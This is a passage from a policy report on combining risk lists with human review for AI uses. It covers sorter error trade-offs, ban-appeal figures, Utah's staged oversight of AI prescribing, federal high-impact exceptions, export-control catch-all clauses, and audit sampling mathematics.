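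Two sorters can have the same F1 score of 0.85 but make very different errors. One might catch 95% of high-risk uses with 77% of its flags correct, while another catches 77% with 95% of its flags correct. The second misses more than four times as many high-risk uses. A company may prefer it to save reviewers' time, but a sorter that screens cases before human review should usually be more like the first, because no reviewer sees the cases it discards.

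Too much caution can also add to reviewers' workload. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a test of AI assistants on questions about the AI Act. In one case, the expected answer was that a system was clearly not high-risk. An assistant that combined GPT-5.5 with document search replied that the system "would not normally be high-risk unless" it fell within a high-risk category or was part of such a system. The judge marked this answer as too ambiguous. A lawyer might write the same sentence, but a sorter that hedges like this on easy cases will send them all to a human reviewer.

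Sorting is also easier than the next step, checking whether high-risk systems comply with requirements such as record keeping and human oversight. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests language models on this second task, and a good score on one task does not guarantee a good score on the other.

A sorter could greatly reduce the number of reviewers the company needs. The models in the appliedAI Institute's startup study caught every high-risk company and wrongly flagged 13% of the rest. If a sorter did as well on the 513 flagged uses, it would keep the 14 dangerous ones and 65 harmless ones, and the company would need 8 reviewers instead of 51. It would probably do worse, because the 499 harmless uses already look dangerous enough to match the list. If it kept half of them, the company would need 26 reviewers.

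The company also has to find out what the sorter gets wrong. Suppose the sorter discards one dangerous use in ten, or about 1.4 a month, along with 434 harmless ones. If reviewers examine a random 10% of the discards, which takes about four more people, they will find a dangerous use once every seven months on average, while about nine others slip through. Testing the sorter on made-up dangerous cases would reveal the problem sooner, if those cases resemble the real ones.

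### What appeals reveal about automated decisions

Anthropic's figures on banned accounts give an idea of how many such decisions AI companies already make. Anthropic published them in *Platform Security* (2025) and its successor, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions). A campaign page by No AI Lockout, *Public Data. Public Sources*, reproduces Anthropic's appeal figures for late 2025.

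| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | – | – |

Reviewing each ban in early 2026 for even one minute would have taken more than 260 full-time reviewers, so software presumably made most of these decisions. Banned users then choose which cases people review by filing appeals. In late 2025, only 3.6% of bans led to an appeal, and about 3% of those appeals succeeded.

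Wrong bans may be more common than one in a thousand, because someone with a free account may find it easier to open another than to appeal. The bans also aren't a count of dangerous uses, since Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a possible reason for a ban. Appeals don't measure how many dangerous uses went undetected.

Appeals add to the workload. The 52,000 appeals of late 2025 would have required nearly 870 reviewers at 12 hours each, or 18 reviewers at 15 minutes each. If users appealed the 11.4 million bans of early 2026 at the same rate, even 15-minute reviews would require about 140 people. The real number could be far lower if, for example, many of the banned accounts had been created in bulk.

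### Checking fewer cases as experience grows

Another way to save reviewers' time is to check every decision at first and fewer later. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health launched a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't prescribe oral medicines or handle severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

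1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. From then on, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily checks in the second and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

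Suppose the app treats 5,000 patients. By the company's account, physicians would do 200 checks in the first stage, 400 in the second and 450 in the third, not counting cases with problems. The total of 1,050 is about a fifth of the checks needed to review every patient once.

Meeting the targets gives limited assurance. Ninety-five agreements out of 100 are consistent with a true agreement rate of about 89% to 98%. If none of the first 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true event rate could still be as high as one in 167, at 95% confidence. This evidence may be enough for a cream that physicians know well, but it would be far too weak for a use that could kill many people at once.

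The reviewers' independence also matters. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so at least one person whose agreement helps move the pilot to its next stage has a tie to the company. The state's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to share data with auditors the office has vetted, which could provide a more independent check.

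Utah had already tried a similar scheme for renewing prescriptions, in a pilot run by the company Doctronic. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the rules require physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That would fall short of the 95% in the acne pilot, though the tasks differ. The state's Medical Licensing Board challenged the pilot, but the AI office declined to suspend it, partly because physicians were still overseeing that phase, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

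In both pilots, physicians review individual decisions by one system. The state examined the acne app as a whole only once, before signing a contract that ties the company to the services in its proposal. After that, each prescription is some evidence about the next, because the same software chooses from the same short list of treatments. A large update to the software would weaken that evidence, and checking every case again would then make sense.

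An office that reviews whole AI applications can learn much less from past cases. If its 513 flags include 300 hiring tools from 300 companies, reviewers may learn from the first hundred which faults to look for, but they still have to check the next company's tool for those faults.

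## Combining a list with review

A company that sends all 513 of its monthly flags to reviewers needs about 51 reviewers, and six dangerous uses still get past its list. It can ease both problems by using the list to decide common, well-understood cases and sending the rest to reviewers. Governments and AI companies already divide cases between lists and reviewers in several ways.

### Using a list to trigger review

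The simplest way to combine a list with review is to review whatever the list flags. The US biology policy of 2026 does this with seven listed outcomes, and projects that couldn't produce any of them don't reach the review body.

Having reviewers check the cases a list flags reduces false alarms, but they can't catch a dangerous use that the list missed. Suppose a list flags 70% of dangerous uses and reviewers recognise 90% of those they see. Together they identify 63%, fewer than the list flagged on its own. If customers, colleagues and journalists can also refer cases, and 30% of the dangerous uses the list missed reach the reviewers this way, the reviewers see 79% of all dangerous uses and identify about 71% of the total.

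### Presumptions that an official can overturn

A list can also create a presumption that a listed use is high-risk unless an official explains in writing why it isn't. US federal agencies have handled their own AI this way since April 2025, under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for the agencies. The White House still listed the memo in July 2026, with no replacement listed. In October the Department of Homeland Security released a new AI policy that follows parts of the memo, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

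Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. The memo lists fifteen categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including emergency services, medical diagnosis, benefit claims and federal hiring. The list isn't exhaustive, so agencies must also apply the definition to uses outside it.

An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and assess its effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. OMB gives agencies three ways to avoid some or all of these requirements.

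| | Determination | Waiver | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An appropriate official, who notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | The chief AI officer |
| Grounds | The use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact | Complying would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The project is limited in scale and duration |
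| Who finds out | The public, through a summary, and OMB if it asks | The public, through a summary, and OMB within 30 days | The agency keeps a central record |
| Renewal | None required | Every year | None, but the pilot must be short |

A determination is easier to get than a waiver, even though it removes all of the requirements and a waiver lifts only particular ones. The chief AI officer doesn't have to approve a determination first but can reverse it at any time.

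Written exceptions can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose officials exempt 90% of the 499 harmless uses on the company's list and mistakenly exempt 20% of the 14 dangerous ones. About 61 flags remain, and 18% of them are correct, up from under 3%. However, officials also miss nearly three more dangerous uses each month.

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which uses OMB's data. They classed 445 as high-impact and another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Officials therefore overturned the presumption in about a fifth of the cases it covered, or more if some of the 445 were never on the list.

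Agencies differ widely in how many of their uses they label high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled 2 of 447. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and pays benefits, so it should have more, but the difference in work alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

The label also doesn't guarantee a review. For 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, agencies gave no information about independent review, though some of these uses may have been reviewed anyway. Agencies reported an established review for only 37. They had until early April 2026 to bring high-impact uses into compliance or stop them, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that some agencies removed high-impact labels around that time. Some of those labels may have been mistakes, but officials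 had a new reason to look for mistakes once the label imposed requirements.

### When AI is the "principal basis" for a decision

Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies justified their exceptions by stating that AI was not the principal basis for the decision, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

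The wording of the list makes this worse, because the presumption covers a listed use only when the AI "serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. An official who thinks a tool is only advisory could conclude that the presumption never applied and record no exception. The 110 recorded exceptions may therefore undercount the listed uses that agencies treated as exempt.

Hiring shows how broadly the exception can apply. Pre-employment screening is on the list, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the result supplies the justification for the decision. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* that OPM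 wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly influence who gets a job.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, a hiring tool stays on the EU's list even if a human reviewer is involved. A program that ranks applicants could therefore be high-risk for a company in Paris but exempt from the extra safeguards at an agency in Washington.

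OPM's reasoning holds only if the official has time to check the tool's work. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The remark wasn't specifically about hiring, but an agency short of staff could easily claim the exception without doing the review that justifies it.

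### Catch-all clauses in export control

Export officials have long had to deal with dangerous items that aren't on their lists. The EU and the United States both publish lists of goods, software and technology that need an export licence. Catch-all clauses extend the requirement to unlisted items when someone knows or suspects a particular danger. An exporter can sell an ordinary laboratory freezer to most buyers without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the buyer will use the freezer to make biological weapons.

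The main catch-all clause in the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the missiles that carry them, and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. A separate clause covers unlisted surveillance technology that may be meant for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The US Export Administration Regulations cover similar weapons and certain military uses.

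| What sets off the main clause | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The government tells the exporter about the danger | The exporter needs a licence | The exporter needs a licence |
| The exporter knows about it | The exporter must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence | The exporter needs a licence |
| The exporter only suspects it | The duty applies only where a member state has extended it to suspicion | The exporter must look into warning signs before going ahead |

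The US definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if an exporter consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Typical warning signs are a buyer who won't explain what a product is for, or one whose business has no need for it. Without such signs, the exporter may generally accept what the buyer says.

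A clause like the one for exporters could require an AI developer to refer any use for review, listed or not, if it knew or had clear signs that a customer was planning serious harm. The clause would cover dangers that nobody had thought to list. But an exporter usually has a named buyer, a delivery address and weeks to ask questions, while an AI company may have millions of users it knows only by an email address. The clause would also give companies a reason to keep few records, unless officials treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

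### Closing a category to the public

A developer can also block a listed category of abilities for everyone by default and have reviewers grant exceptions to applicants they have checked, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, through one of two verification programmes.

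OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation, and to describe their planned work. For its *Life science research special access program*, which is open to selected institutions, OpenAI also considers biosafety and security controls. In describing that programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

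This approach saves reviewers a lot of time because they judge organisations instead of requests. At 12 hours per application, reviewing 100 laboratories takes 1,200 hours, or about ten months' work for one reviewer. If each laboratory then sends 2,000 biology requests a month, that work replaces 200,000 separate decisions every month.

The reviewers also learn who the user is and what the setting is, which a filter can't determine from a single request. For example, a hospital's security tester can show them a contract with the hospital, while an extortion gang would have to forge one.

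After approving an organisation, the developer depends on it to control its own people. A university may pass every check and still have a student with bad intentions or a stolen password. Small laboratories and independent researchers may also find it harder to prove that they are legitimate. Closing a category works only for a model that the developer runs itself, because someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards.

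### Turning past decisions into list entries

Reviewers who publish their decisions help others predict how similar cases will turn out. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with the reasons. It also encourages them to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. In biology, the new review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations but leave out anything that could compromise security.

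Once enough review decisions agree, they can become a rule on the list. Suppose reviewers examine 40 hiring tools and require the same safeguards for 38. A list entry for hiring tools could then make those safeguards automatic. Whoever writes the entry should first find out how the other two differed, because 38 out of 40 is consistent with a true share of hiring tools needing the safeguards anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

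The US government once turned a case-by-case decision into a list entry within weeks. In August 2022 it told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell two of its AI chips to China, citing the risk of military use. Such an order binds only the company that receives it. In October the Commerce Department added chips of that performance to its control list, which applies to every exporter. The entry also let engineers see exactly where the boundary was, and Nvidia designed a chip for China that fell just outside it by having slower connections to other chips. The department rewrote the entry a year later.

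Precedents can also shrink a list. Anex-Ries noted that OPM's reasoning about hiring was similar to what several agencies had already written in their inventories. Individual exceptions had become general advice that other agencies can now follow without working through the question again.

Published decisions are useful only if they contain enough detail to compare cases. Friedler told FedScoop that some agencies, Veterans Affairs in particular, published less about their safeguards for 2025 than for 2024. Some agencies also fail to keep the identification numbers that let outsiders follow a use from one year to the next.

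### What audits add

All these methods depend on someone recognising a dangerous use. An audit checks a sample of the uses that nobody referred. The 2026 biology policy lets the review body audit up to a quarter of scientists' signed negative attestations.

Suppose scientists sign eight false attestations in a year and auditors select a quarter of all attestations at random. The auditors have a 75% chance of missing each false one, so the chance of missing all eight is 0.75^8, or about 10%, and the chance of selecting at least one is about 90%.

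But an auditor may read a false attestation and believe it. If auditors recognise half of the false attestations they see, each false attestation has only a 12.5% chance of being detected (0.25 × 0.5). The chance of detecting at least one of the eight is then 1 − 0.875^8, or about 66%.

| Share audited | Chance of drawing at least one of eight | Chance of detecting at least one, if auditors recognise half | Average number detected |
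|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 57% | 34% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 90% | 66% | 1 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 90% | 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 4 |

The auditors have a 66% chance of finding at least one false attestation, but on average they detect one and miss seven. Training them to recognise every false attestation they audit would help as much as doubling the number of audits. These figures assume that the pool of attestations is large and that the auditors' mistakes are independent. If all the auditors share a blind spot, they may miss the same kind of project every time.

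Audits can deter people as well as catch them. A scientist who lies has a one-in-eight chance of being caught, so lying isn't worthwhile if being caught would hurt the scientist more than seven times as much as the lie would help. Losing up to five years of federal funding is probably more than seven times as bad as going through a 90-day review. The threat of an audit has much less effect on scientists who honestly fail to see the danger.

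An audit also gives a rough estimate of how much the system misses, which is otherwise very hard to measure. If auditors check a quarter of the attestations, recognise half of the false ones and find one, the best estimate is that the whole pool contains eight false attestations. Because that estimate rests on a single finding, the true number could be anywhere from 1 to about 45. Even if the auditors find none, there could be as many as 24.

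Auditors can detect more false attestations by concentrating on the groups most likely to submit them. For example, 200 of 1,000 attestations might come from virus laboratories and include six of the eight false ones. If auditors check all 200 and draw 50 more at random from the rest, they detect about three false attestations instead of one, with the same 250 audits. The random audits are still necessary, because otherwise everyone outside the virus laboratories would know that nobody was checking their attestations.

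Auditors need a record to draw from, and OMB's inventory provides one for federal AI because agencies must report ordinary uses as well as high-impact ones. About 3,050 entries carry neither the high-impact label nor a recorded exception. Checking a quarter of those for an hour each would take one reviewer a little over six months. Some outside checking already happens. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify its high-impact uses better, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

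### Four uses compared

To compare the methods, imagine four products that all deserve a closer look. OMB's fifteen categories will serve as the list, as if they applied to everyone instead of only to federal agencies. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- With a list alone, officials compare the product's stated purpose with the categories when it goes on sale.
- With review alone, the developer decides whether to refer the product to a committee, which examines it once.
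- In the combination, listed uses go to review unless an official writes an exception. Developers of unlisted products sign a negative attestation or refer themselves, and auditors check a quarter of the attestations. A catch-all clause covers misuse that a developer knows about or deliberately ignores, and a new purpose requires a new check.

| Use | List alone | Review alone | Combination | How the combination can still fail |
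|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design tool offered to universities | Not flagged if the stated purpose is medicines and enzymes | Flagged if the developer refers it | Flagged by referral or audit; reviewers can limit access to vetted universities | A member of an approved university designs a toxin |
| Voice-cloning app | Not flagged, because no category covers it | Flagged if the developer refers it | Flagged by referral or audit, or once the developer learns of fraud | The first victims lose money before anyone reports it |
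| Software that ranks emergency calls | Flagged | Probably flagged | Flagged, then reviewed for faults | An official writes that the dispatcher makes the decision |
| General-purpose agent later used for benefit claims | Not flagged when sold | Probably not flagged when sold | Flagged when its purpose changes | Nobody reports the change |

The list has an entry for designing hazardous biological agents, but a tool that designs harmless proteins doesn't obviously fit it. The US biology policy also generally wouldn't apply to the tool until someone proposed to make a dangerous design. Reviewers could ask whether the tool will redesign a toxin on request and, if so, restrict that function to vetted users.

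The voice-cloning app would have been easier to flag before April 2025, when M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memo that listed replicating a person's likeness or voice without express consent. OMB merged the old memo's two risk categories into one, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, and the new list has no such entry.

If developers refer 30% of apps like this one and the audit detects an eighth of the rest, about 39% would be flagged before release. That is better than review alone, and far better than a list that flags none, but most such apps would still go on sale unexamined. For those, the catch-all clause would apply only after someone had misused the app and the developer had heard about it.

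The list flags all software for emergency calls, whether or not it works. Reviewers can then add detail, for example by testing whether the software gives a lower priority to callers with strong accents or what happens when it crashes.

The agent is the hardest case because it has no dangerous purpose when it goes on sale. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that in 2025 more than three quarters of the larger agencies had given a major AI chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Any employee who handles claims could start asking such a system who qualifies. Under OMB's memo, a significant change in a system's purpose calls for a new assessment, but the employee may see the new use as one more task for the same program.

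Official reuse can cause the same problem. DHS's new policy encourages its offices to share AI models. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that one office may use a model that another office reviewed for a different mission, and that the privacy and civil rights analysis might then be entirely different.

### The case against combining

An office that checks every case against a list and sends some on to review has to pay for both methods. At the prices in the earlier cost example, the list costs $2 million up front and $500 per case, and each review costs $20,000.

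| Share of cases sent to review | Cases needed before the combination costs less than review alone |
|---|---|
| 5% | 109 |
| 50% | 211 |
| 90% | 1,334 |

If more than 97.5% of cases go on to review, the combination never becomes cheaper than review alone. This could happen if companies contested every entry on the list. At these prices, an office with only a few dozen cases a year is better off with reviewers alone, unless it can use a list someone else wrote.

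Dividing the work can also make each person less careful. Under the 2026 biology policy, a scientist, an institutional official, a local committee, a funding agency and a national review body may all examine the same proposal. If three independent checkers each catch half of the dangerous projects, together they catch 87.5%. If each relies on the other two and catches only 20%, together they catch about 49%, slightly less than the 50% that one careful checker would catch alone. A reviewer may also treat a product's absence from the list as evidence that it is safe, while the people who wrote the list assume reviewers will catch anything missing from it.

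OMB deals with part of this by requiring a named person to accept the risk of each high-impact use. However, no one has to accept the risk of a use that hasn't been recognised as high-impact.

The most serious objection is that exceptions can gradually make the list ineffective. The DHS policy that took effect in September 2026 prohibits improper large-scale surveillance, but it also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Bowman said that the officer can do this without independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told Wilkinson. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact uses. But Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects that any competent officer could write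 a justification for a waiver.

Exceptions are still necessary, because a list without any would stop harmless work. To keep them from becoming routine, an agency could require someone outside the project to approve each one, publish the reasons and let it expire after a year. It could also audit exceptions at a higher rate than ordinary attestations, since they involve uses already listed as dangerous. Checking all 110 federal exceptions from 2025 at 12 hours each would take 1,320 hours, or 11 months of one reviewer's time.
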